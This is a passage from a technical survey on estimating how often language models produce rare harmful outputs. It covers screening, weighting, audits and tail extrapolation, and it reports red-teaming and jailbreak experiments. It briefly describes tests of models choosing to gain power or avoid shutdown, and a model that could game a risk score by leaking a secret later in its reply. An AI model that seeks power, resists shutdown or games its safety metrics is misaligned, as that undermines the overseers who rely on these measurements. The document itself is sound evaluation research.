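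In Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unstable requests varied widely by topic. He sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. By this measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A ranking trained on such data would probably favour copyright requests. One harmful answer about self-harm could matter far more than many reproduced song lyrics, but a yes-or-no judge records only how often harmful answers occur, not how severe they are.

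The prompts ranked highest may also repeat the same fault. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), a study of image classifiers, notes that failing inputs often cluster together because they share an underlying defect. It classifies faults by the type of mistake, such as labelling a 7 as a 1. The inputs its own method ranked first covered a less diverse set of faults than those chosen by two rival methods. Broadwater and Broadwater count failing prompts, so their 201 discoveries could reflect many separate weaknesses or only a few.

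When the screen finds too few failures to train a predictor, training it on another source of failures can help. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand but still fell about once in 110,000 attempts. They trained a predictor on earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often, and used it to choose starting positions likely to cause a fall. They then found a failure after a median of 33 attempts. In a driving simulator, the method took five attempts, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

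The method works only if the finished agent's failures are related to those of its earlier versions, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Safety training might remove a language model's common failures and leave unrelated rare ones. A search guided by the old failures would then pick the wrong prompts. The grouped test on AIRBench shows that a ranking can carry over to new intents within one benchmark, but it provides no evidence about new subject areas or real traffic.

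### When a screen is worth using

Screening makes most sense for a developer who wants examples of failures to repair and can start with the common ones. For Qwen, the five-rollout screen and the follow-up of the top tenth would take about 102,000 rollouts, 12% of the long run's 854,000. They would find 972 of the 1,561 prompts that failed in either run, or 62%. These would include nearly all the prompts that fail most often, since a prompt that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of passing all five rollouts.

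A small screen also usually identifies a model's most common type of response to a request. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label among five responses matched the most common label among all 20 for 96.3% of requests. But a request that gets four harmful answers and 16 refusals counts as a refusal by this measure, so the result is little evidence of whether a screen catches occasional failures.

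The case against screening is strongest when the evaluator needs a complete list of failing prompts, or when users can retry a request many times. Screening is also risky when nobody knows how the harm is distributed, because it could miss 2% of the total or 98%. If the judge makes few false alarms, the evaluator can look for signs of a large loss by counting the prompts that failed exactly once, but this doesn't identify which failing prompts the screen discarded.

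It is hard to notice when a screen drops a prompt that would later fail, because dropped prompts are not tested again. Broadwater and Broadwater could count these failures only because they ran 150 rollouts on every prompt, which a screen is meant to avoid. An evaluator could find some of them with far fewer rollouts by retesting each dropped prompt with a small, known probability.

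## How can an evaluator screen prompts and still report a valid rate?

A screen biases the overall rate when the prompts it discards have no chance of further testing. An evaluator can avoid this by giving every prompt a known chance of a retest, however small, and dividing each retested prompt's result by that chance. If a prompt had a 1 in 20 chance of a retest, its result counts 20 times, because it stands in for prompts the evaluator did not retest. Statisticians call this method, published in 1952, *Horvitz–Thompson weighting*.

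### Dividing by the chance of a retest

Suppose that after the screen, each of $N$ prompts has a probability $\pi_i$ of receiving $r$ fresh rollouts. Let $I_i$ be 1 if prompt $i$ gets them and 0 if not, and let $\hat p_i$ be the share of them that are harmful. The estimated overall harm rate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{I_i\,\hat p_i}{\pi_i}.$$

The choice of prompts does not depend on the fresh rollouts, so the expected value of each term is $\pi_i \times p_i/\pi_i = p_i$. The average of these is the true overall rate. A poor screen wastes rollouts, but it doesn't bias the estimate unless some $\pi_i$ is zero, in which case that prompt's harm is left out of the sum.

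*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses the same argument to estimate, from a weighted sample, how many correct detections, false alarms and misses a language model would produce on a full dataset. According to the paper, the argument fails if the model's answers depend on which items are in the sample. This could happen in an agent test where one task leaves behind files that affect the next.

The evaluator can still use the screening rollouts by averaging them separately and combining that average with the main estimate at a fixed weight, as Shen and colleagues do with their pilot. The two estimates are uncorrelated, so the best weights are inversely proportional to their variances.

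If the evaluator selects prompts independently of one another, the variance of the weighted estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i}\,p_i^2 + \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{r\,\pi_i}\right].$$

Both terms grow quickly as $\pi_i$ approaches zero, and running more rollouts per prompt reduces only the second. Suppose the screen discards 9,000 of 10,000 prompts, including one with a harm probability of 10%. That prompt contributes 0.00001 to the true overall rate. The table shows how much it adds to the estimate if the evaluator retests it.

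| Chance of a retest | Expected retests among the 9,000 | Added to the estimate if retested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 0.00002 |
| 1 in 20 | 450 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.01 |

If the evaluator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting the prompt, they will almost always miss it, and when they do select it, they will report an overall rate of about 1% or more. A higher minimum chance of selection prevents these jumps, much as mixing in naive rollouts caps the weights in importance sampling. However, it also uses more of the budget on prompts that are probably safe.

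*Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) mentions *Hájek weights* as an option when some prompts have a very small chance of being drawn. The evaluator divides the weighted total by the sum of the drawn prompts' weights instead of by $N$. The estimate can then never exceed the highest rate observed on any prompt, but it is no longer exactly unbiased.

In the AIRBench study, 790 of the 4,923 prompts that passed Qwen's screen were hidden failures. Retesting a random tenth of those prompts would have found about 79 of the failures. Multiplying that count by ten would have estimated the total with a relative error of about 10%, using a tenth of the rollouts needed to retest all 4,923. The evaluator could still retest every prompt that a ranking marks as risky, as long as each of the others has a known chance of being retested.

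### Auditing what the screen discarded

Testing the kept prompts more thoroughly can't show how much harm the screen missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* for any filter that keeps some items and discards the rest. Two models could behave identically on the kept prompts, while on the discarded prompts one never fails and the other always does. Results from the kept prompts would be the same for both, so any bound that is valid for every model must allow for the second. If the screen discarded 90% of the prompts, the upper bound on missed failures can't be lower than 90% of all prompts.

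They also prove a lower bound on how many discarded prompts an audit must inspect. An audit that always succeeds when no prompts can fail must inspect at least about 95 on average to rule out 90 or more failing prompts among 9,000 with 95% confidence. This holds even if the audit uses earlier results to choose each prompt. Simple random sampling needs 295, so a better method could reduce the number of inspections by at most about two thirds. These figures assume that inspecting a prompt settles whether it can fail, which may take hundreds of rollouts.

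#### Many prompts or many rollouts

Suppose the screen keeps 1,000 of 10,000 prompts, and the evaluator has 45,000 rollouts to audit the 9,000 it discarded. A *deep* audit runs 100 rollouts on each of 450 randomly chosen discarded prompts, and a *broad* audit runs five on each of the 9,000. Each discarded prompt has a 1 in 20 chance of being included in the deep audit, so the evaluator weights those results by 20. The broad audit needs no such weight because it includes every discarded prompt.

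If nine of the discarded prompts fail 10% of the time and the others never do, each audit produces 4.5 harmful rollouts on average. But the deep audit leaves out all nine prompts 63% of the time ($0.95^9$), and its 45,000 rollouts are then all clean. The broad audit runs each of the nine five times and sees no harmful rollouts only 0.9% of the time ($0.9^{45}$). Running a prompt again after a few clean rollouts gives more information about that prompt but none about the 8,550 prompts outside the deep audit.

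The same difference affects what an evaluator can conclude from a clean audit. Let $\eta$ be the average harm probability of the 9,000 discarded prompts. For a given $\eta$, the chance that a broad audit is clean is highest when every prompt has the same harm probability, when it equals $(1-\eta)^{45{,}000}$. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on $\eta$ of 3/45,000, or 1 in 15,000.

A deep audit is most likely to be clean if the harm is concentrated in a few prompts that always fail. The probability that an audited prompt is not one of them is $1-\eta$, however many rollouts it receives, so the chance of a clean audit is about $(1-\eta)^{450}$. The upper limit is 3/450, or 1 in 150. The 45,000 rollouts support no stronger guarantee than 450 single rollouts on different prompts would.

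| What a clean audit supports (95% confidence) | Deep: 450 prompts, 100 rollouts each | Broad: 9,000 prompts, 5 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the discarded prompts' average harm probability | 0.66% | 0.0067% |
| Most discarded prompts that could fail at least 3% of the time | 62 | 19 |
| Upper limit on the harm probability of one audited prompt | 3% | 45% |
| Smallest share of all harm in the kept prompts, if they fail 2% of the time on average | 25% | 97% |

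The last row shows the screen's *recall*, which SCARCE estimates from labelled failures. The kept prompts contribute $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$ to the overall harm rate. After a clean broad audit, the discarded prompts contribute at most 0.00006, so the overall rate is between 0.2% and 0.206%, ignoring any error in the 2% figure. After a clean deep audit, the overall rate could be as high as 0.8%.

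The broad audit is also more precise when harm appears. If 90 of the 9,000 prompts fail 10% of the time, both audits yield about 45 harmful rollouts, but in the deep audit these come from only four or five prompts. The deep audit's relative error is 48%, compared with 14% for the broad audit.

A deep audit makes sense when the evaluator wants to know about individual prompts. It directly estimates the share of prompts that fail within 100 tries, which matters if users can retry. A broad audit can estimate that share only with a model of how harm probabilities vary across prompts. Deep audits also suit agent tasks that are hard to set up but easy to repeat.

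If the screen ran five rollouts per prompt and discarded the prompts with no harmful rollouts, the discarded prompts have 45,000 harmless rollouts between them. These rollouts don't count as an audit, because the screen would have kept any prompt that produced a harmful one.

#### Keeping the audit separate from the screen

An audit can be valid even if the score used for screening is inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about sorting a model's answers into groups by its stated confidence. The audit is valid because the evaluator samples at random within each group and weights each group by its size, so the confidence scores need not match the true error rates.

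Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the evaluator to finalize the screen and the audit rule before looking at any audit results. An evaluator who adjusts the screen to catch failures found in the audit can't use the same audit to certify the new screen, because that screen was designed around those failures.

Lawyers who use software to find relevant documents in large collections sample the unreviewed pile to estimate its *elusion*, the share of documents in it that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points, became oddly popular in the field. That margin would be too wide to be useful for estimating the rate of a rare harm.

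*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice called "accept on zero", in which reviewers stop if a random sample of the unreviewed pile contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they add the sample to the training data, continue the review and test again later. Repeating the test until it passes raises the chance of a wrong pass above that of a single test. If an unsafe pool has a 5% chance of passing each audit and doesn't improve in between, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

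An evaluator who plans up to ten audits can instead allow each a 0.5% chance of error, which keeps the total below 5%. Each audit then needs about 1.8 times as many clean rollouts to support the same limit.

### Time to the first unsafe response

Davidov and colleagues apply the same weighting to a different question, how many responses a prompt can produce before the first unsafe one. They use *survival analysis*, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live after a diagnosis. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the survival time is *censored*, meaning researchers know only that it exceeds the length of the study. The waiting time for a prompt with 200 clean rollouts is also censored, because it is known only to be more than 200. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) treats attacks on agents similarly, counting how many strategies an attacker tries before the first success.

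In a harm test, the evaluator sets the limit on rollouts for each prompt and so knows the chance of observing any given waiting time, whereas patients in a medical study may drop out for unknown reasons. Davidov and colleagues use this knowledge to allocate the budget where it is most informative.

Their method gives each new prompt a lower bound on its waiting time. With a target of 90%, the bound should hold for nine prompts in ten. If a prompt's harm probability is 1 in 1,000, for example, a bound of about 105 rollouts would hold 90% of the time. A neural network, trained on prompts with many rollouts each, first estimates the number of rollouts $\hat q_\tau(x)$ within which prompt $x$ has probability $\tau$ of producing a harmful output. Using $\tau = 0.1$ would give the right bound if these estimates were perfect.

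#### Correcting the predictions

Because they are not perfect, the method tests the predictions on $n$ separate calibration prompts. It gives each calibration prompt a limit $f_i$, based on a cautiously high value of $\tau$ such as 0.2. With probability $\pi_i$, the evaluator runs the prompt until it fails or reaches its limit. Otherwise, the evaluator doesn't run it at all, because a run that stops short of the limit without a failure would not show whether the bound held. The estimated share of prompts that fail before their bound is

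$$\hat\alpha(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{I_i}{\pi_i}\,\mathbf{1}\{T_i < \hat q_\tau(X_i)\},$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the evaluator runs prompt $i$, $T_i$ is its waiting time, and the last factor is 1 if it fails before the bound and 0 otherwise. This is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate. The method then picks the largest $\tau$ for which the estimate, at that value and all smaller ones, is at most 10%.

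To choose the probabilities, Davidov and colleagues minimise the average weight $1/\pi_i$ while keeping the expected number of rollouts, $\sum_i f_i\pi_i$, within the budget. A small increase in $\pi_i$ lowers the weight at a rate of $1/\pi_i^2$ and adds expected rollouts at a rate of $f_i$. The average is lowest when the reduction per added rollout is the same for every prompt, so $\pi_i$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{f_i}$, up to a maximum of 1. A prompt with a limit of 400 is therefore half as likely to be run as one with a limit of 100, unless either probability has reached the maximum.

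They also cap every limit at some number $M$, so no weight exceeds $\gamma = nM/B$ (or 1, if that is larger), where $B$ is the total budget. With an average of 100 rollouts per prompt and a cap of 1,000, the weights are at most 10.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the share of new prompts that last as long as their bound is at least

$$0.9 - \sqrt{\frac{2\gamma^2+5}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}$$

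for a target of 90%. This holds however inaccurate the neural network is, but large weights quickly make it useless. With 45,000 calibration prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, a maximum weight of 10 guarantees coverage of 78%. A maximum weight of 100 guarantees nothing, because the subtracted term exceeds 1.

The cap also limits how large a bound the method can report. With a maximum weight of 2 and an average of 100 rollouts per prompt, no bound can exceed 200 rollouts, even for a prompt that would take a million rollouts to fail. The method can identify prompts that are likely to fail soon, but it can't certify very low harm probabilities on a small budget.

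#### Choosing limits before seeing responses

The rollout limit for a prompt may depend on its text but not on the responses it has produced. Suppose every prompt has a 50% chance of being selected for a full run, so each result counts double. The evaluator then tries a few rollouts on the prompts that weren't selected and gives a full run to any that produces a borderline answer. If all the prompts that fail early give a borderline answer first, they all get full runs but still count double, and the estimated failure share is twice the true one. Stopping at the first unsafe response is allowed, because the evaluator has then observed the waiting time.

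The guarantee requires the calibration prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution as future prompts, but responses to the same prompt don't have to be independent. It applies only on average over prompts, so an evaluator who selects the prompts with the highest bounds can't assume that 90% of them will last as long as predicted. Using the bounds as a new screen would therefore bring back the selection problem.

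#### Results on simulated and real prompts

In a simulation with 100,000 prompts, 90% had harm probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the rest between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The optimised method's coverage stayed close to the 90% target with budgets from 10 to 1,200 rollouts per calibration prompt, and it varied least between runs. Setting the limits at random without regard to the prompt gave coverage far below 90% at small budgets.

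The test on real text used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxic output. Llama 3.2 1B completed the first half of each sentence, and an automated classifier judged the result. The optimised method again came close to 90% at every budget. The uncorrected predictions were too cautious. With about 19,900 calibration prompts and a maximum weight of 2, the formula guarantees about 86%.

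The budget in these comparisons covers only the calibration prompts. Training the neural network took 500 rollouts on each of nearly 50,000 prompts, or about 25 million of the 30 million in the whole experiment. An evaluator without similar past results would have to generate them first. The network also predicted early failures for most prompts, so the test provides little evidence about harm that occurs once in a million responses.

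#### Filling in results for skipped prompts

In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) extend the method to agent tasks that arrive one at a time. They predict an upper limit on the number of steps an agent needs to succeed, and adjust later limits based on how often earlier ones were too low. An evaluator may use results from earlier tasks to choose the chance of observing the next one, but that chance must stay above a fixed minimum.

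They also reduce the variance by filling in a prediction for each task they don't observe. Let $\rho$ be the predicted chance that the limit is too low, and let $e$ be 1 if it really is too low and 0 if not. The estimate for one task is

$$\rho + \frac{I}{\pi}(e-\rho).$$

The correction $I/\pi$ averages 1, so the predictions cancel out and the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The variance is lowest when $\rho$ equals the true chance. On software engineering, document retrieval and instruction-following tasks, the method's coverage was closer to its target than a calibrated baseline's, and its limits were tighter. An evaluator auditing discarded prompts could use a predicted harm probability in the same way.

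### When the evaluator needs a decision

Predictions can also guide which prompts to test, but the obvious way to use them can backfire. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) considers a developer who must decide whether an update made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither. A language model predicts the outcome for every prompt. People then label prompts one at a time, correcting the predictions as above, and stop once the evidence is conclusive.

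Their test, *SOLD*, starts with a *wealth* of 1 and, before each label, bets some of it against the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is profitable on average, so by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check the wealth after every label and stop at any time, which would not be valid for a lawyer who repeats "accept on zero".

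#### Why low variance can mean slow evidence

Neyman allocation labels prompts in proportion to the uncertainty of the predictions. Suppose the prediction gives a 99% chance that only the new version answers a prompt correctly. Neyman allocation labels this prompt about a sixth as often as one where the two versions are equally likely to win. But if the confident prediction is wrong, the correction is large, and dividing it by a small labelling probability makes it much larger.

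The wealth must never go negative, so each bet has to be small enough that even the worst possible label wouldn't make it negative. A single prompt with a large potential correction and a small labelling probability forces every bet to be small, so evidence accumulates slowly even if that correction never occurs. SOLD avoids this by making each prompt's labelling probability at least proportional to its *downside*, the furthest its outcome could fall below the prediction.

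The table shows how many labels other methods needed, as a multiple of the number SOLD needed. The simulations used pools of 3,000 prompts. The tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, compared four pairs of model versions and used predictions from Claude Opus 5.5.

| Choice of prompts | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with predictions | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman, half uniform, with predictions | 1.64 | 1.82 |
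| Uniform, without predictions | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman, with predictions | 6.49 | 9.47 |

In the hardest simulated case, raising the accuracy of the predictions from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels Neyman allocation needed from 1,426 to 2,743. SOLD needed only 518 at the higher accuracy. No method made a wrong decision on MMLU-Pro, so the methods that needed more labels were no less reliable there. An evaluator who wants a simple rule could choose prompts uniformly and still use the predictions to correct the estimate, but this needed 16–36% more labels than SOLD on average.

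#### Deciding whether harm is below a limit

These tests concern accuracy, but the same reasoning applies when deciding whether the overall harm rate is below some limit $L$. The worst surprise is then a harmful rollout from a prompt that looked safe. Neyman allocation samples a prompt with a predicted harm probability of 0.1% about a sixteenth as often as one at 50%. Zhou and colleagues' rule, however, gives the 0.1% prompt twice the minimum sampling rate of the 50% prompt, because its outcome could exceed the prediction by 0.999 rather than 0.5.

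Suppose the evaluator samples prompts uniformly, without using predictions, and bets that the harm rate is below $L$. Each rollout multiplies the wealth by $1 + \lambda(L - h)$, where $h$ is 1 for a harmful rollout and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The largest bet that can't make the wealth negative is $\lambda = 1/(1-L)$, which multiplies the wealth by $1/(1-L)$ after every clean rollout. After $n$ clean rollouts, the wealth reaches 20 when $(1-L)^n = 0.05$, which gives the rule of three again. With this bet, the first harmful rollout reduces the wealth to zero, so an evaluator who expects to see some harm must bet less and run more rollouts.

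Even with better predictions, the evaluator still needs on the order of $3/L$ rollouts if any prompt could turn out harmful, whichever prompts they choose. This follows from Zhou and colleagues' limit on how fast the wealth can grow.

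## Can extrapolation replace rollouts that the budget cannot cover?

To show that the overall harm rate is below a limit $L$, an evaluator needs on the order of $3/L$ rollouts, and for very small limits no budget is large enough. For example, OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic prompts, loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). One possible solution is *extrapolation*, in which the evaluator measures harm where it is common enough to see, fits a trend and extends it. The trend can run across prompts, from a small test set to a much larger deployment, or across models, from a less safe model to the one under test.

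### The most dangerous prompt in a larger set

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how dangerous the worst of $n$ deployment prompts will be if the evaluator can test only $m$. They call the probability that a prompt produces harmful output its *elicitation probability*, and the highest one among the $n$ prompts the *worst-query risk*. They forecast this risk with $Q(n)$, the elicitation probability exceeded by one prompt in $n$.

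Their method converts each harm probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that for high scores

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

The evaluator fits this line to the ten highest scores by least squares and extends it to the point where $S = 1/n$.

The assumption comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions, and the line is right if the family is the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues therefore call this the *Gumbel-tail method*. They expect a Gumbel partly by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so only data can show whether the assumption holds for a given set of prompts.

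Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a harm probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. In this example, the line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest harm probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
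| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

The same line gives the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It also gives the *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one harmful rollout when each of the $n$ prompts runs once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

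Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, running each one once carries a 63% chance of at least one failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. The models were two versions of Claude from 2024 and their base models. To save compute, the team calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline, a log-normal model, fits a bell curve to all the scores.

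| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average error in orders of magnitude | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, average error in orders of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. As the test set grew from 100 prompts to 1,000, the forecast's average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3, while the baseline's barely changed.

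A single sentence is a poor proxy for harm because a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 answers per prompt, or 500 where failures were rare, and counted those that contained a key term. Extrapolation had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Reporting the highest rate in the test set gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three.

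This more realistic test needed failures common enough to count. A prompt with no harmful answers has a measured harm probability of zero and a score of minus infinity, so the evaluator can fit the line only after at least ten prompts have produced harmful answers. The method reduces the number of prompts to test, but the evaluator still has to estimate each harm probability near the top. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping prompts early if they are unlikely to reach the top ten, or estimating their harm probabilities by importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu propose their splitting method for estimating these probabilities.

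The forecasts also worked on a milder kind of misbehaviour. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), then gave the same model these prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Where no tested system prompt had raised that probability to 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the forecasts had a smaller advantage in the cases where an evaluator most needs them.

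### Choosing between two prompt generators

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to allocate a red-teaming budget. In their experiment, a red team tries to find the single most dangerous prompt, using either Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate prompts. Sonnet costs 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, depending on the setting, so the choice might be between 50,000 prompts from Haiku and 5,000 from Sonnet. The team tests 100 to 1,000 prompts from each, extends each generator's line to the full budget, and chooses the generator with the higher forecast.

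Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better generator 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the generator that won more often. When the two outcomes differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The 54% baseline covers all the settings, so it is not a fair comparison for the 79%.

The red team wants the generator whose prompts reach the highest maximum harm rate, which depends on how varied the prompts are and how many the budget allows. A best-arm algorithm that compared average harm rates could therefore pick the wrong generator. In one example, Sonnet's prompts were more dangerous than the same number of Haiku's and improved faster as the number grew, but the forecasts correctly favoured using ten times as many prompts from Haiku.

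### When the line is wrong

In an independent test, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the Gumbel-tail method's forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case among another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

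They trace the error to three sources, including noise in the few top scores and curvature in the true tail, which may bend away from the line in either direction. With ten scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, the noise pushes the forecast upwards on average, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

The third source is a dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. If one prompt in 5,000 is of that kind, a test of 500 prompts has a 90% chance of including none, while a deployment of 50,000 will include about ten. When the test includes none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and its forecast is too low.

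No method can forecast a model's behaviour on rare prompts from its behaviour on common ones if the two are barely related. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose fine-tuning the model so that its tail follows the line that the forecast extrapolates. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, the fine-tuning cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2.

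Training against a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy. The score in the password game covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later in the reply instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from a four-billion-parameter model and found no leaks after training, compared with 388 before.

### Unseen prompts without a fitted line

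Angell and colleagues make a more cautious forecast from their importance-sampling estimates. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most $\tau$. The chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

They take $F$ directly from the tested prompts without fitting a tail, although they present this as an application of extreme value theory. They randomly split their 7,725 paraphrased requests, using 30% to estimate $F$ and the rest as the deployment set. The forecasts closely matched the results at different thresholds.

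The split made the task easier than it would be in a real deployment. Nearly every original request had paraphrases in both parts, so almost all the new prompts were rewordings of requests the evaluator had already tested. The test was still meaningful, because wording alone can change the harm probability by orders of magnitude, but it provides no evidence about unfamiliar requests.

Without a fitted tail, the forecast also can't go beyond the worst prompt in the test. If one of 2,300 tested prompts exceeds the threshold, the forecast is a 35% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does. If none exceeds it, the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. But by the rule of three, up to 3 in 2,300 prompts could still exceed the threshold, which would make the chance for 1,000 new prompts 73%. Jones and colleagues forecast beyond the worst tested prompt by assuming that their fitted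 line continues there.

### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

Evaluators also extrapolate from a few attempts per prompt to many. The share of prompts for which all $k$ attempts fail often falls as a power of $k$, as in the beta-binomial model of repeated attacks. This is puzzling because, if each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $k$ fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially.

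Schaeffer and colleagues explain the difference by the prompts that almost never fail. Suppose harm probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average share of prompts that resist $k$ attempts is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1},$$

or about 1% after 100 attempts. Most of the prompts still standing have harm probabilities below about $1/k$, and the even spread puts about $1/k$ of all prompts in that range. A different concentration of prompts near zero gives a different power. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this kind of concentration near zero.

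Llama 3 8B was an exception in data from 159 HarmBench prompts. Every prompt jailbroke it within the sampling budget, so there was no concentration of prompts with per-attempt success rates near zero, and the share of prompts that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law as attempts increased.

A forecast for many attempts depends on prompts that the evaluator has probably not seen fail. After ten attempts each, a prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries and one that fails once in a million will usually both have no failures. After 10,000 attempts each, the first has almost certainly failed, but there is only a 1% chance that the second has.

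The obvious way to forecast is to plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the harm probabilities and calculate the curve from it. On synthetic data, their method estimated the power-law exponent with about a tenth of the straight-line method's error, which is equivalent to needing 100 to 10,000 times less compute.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that when samples were limited, the straight line often predicted success rates above 100% and the fitted distribution consistently underestimated the rates for large numbers of attempts. Their method fits a beta-binomial model directly to the counts and gives the next attempt to the prompt with the fewest successes so far. Its predictions were the most accurate on jailbreaks, mathematics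 and programming problems.

The allocation rule has some theory behind it. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of rollouts for a prompt is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}},$$

which is largest at $p = 1/(2k)$. To predict the outcome of 1,000 attempts, an evaluator should therefore concentrate on prompts that fail about once in 2,000 tries. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that, on real data, they could not easily separate the benefit of this allocation from that of the better fit.

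### From a less safe model to the tested one

*Logit Path Extrapolation*, a method from May 2026, follows a trend across models while the prompt stays fixed. It needs a less safe variant of the tested model. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, or *logit*, and the method blends the two models' logits:

$$\ell_\alpha = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{tested}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{less safe}}.$$

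At $\alpha = 0$ the blend is the less safe model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the tested model. The method's developers observed that once the harm rate is well below 100%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. The evaluator can therefore measure harm in blends where it is common and extend the line:

1. Start at $\alpha = 0.95$ and move towards the less safe model in steps of 0.05, running ten rollouts at each step, until at least half are harmful.
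2. Move back towards the tested model, running up to 100 rollouts at each step, until a step produces no harmful rollouts.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the harm rates below 50% and read off its value at $\alpha = 1$.

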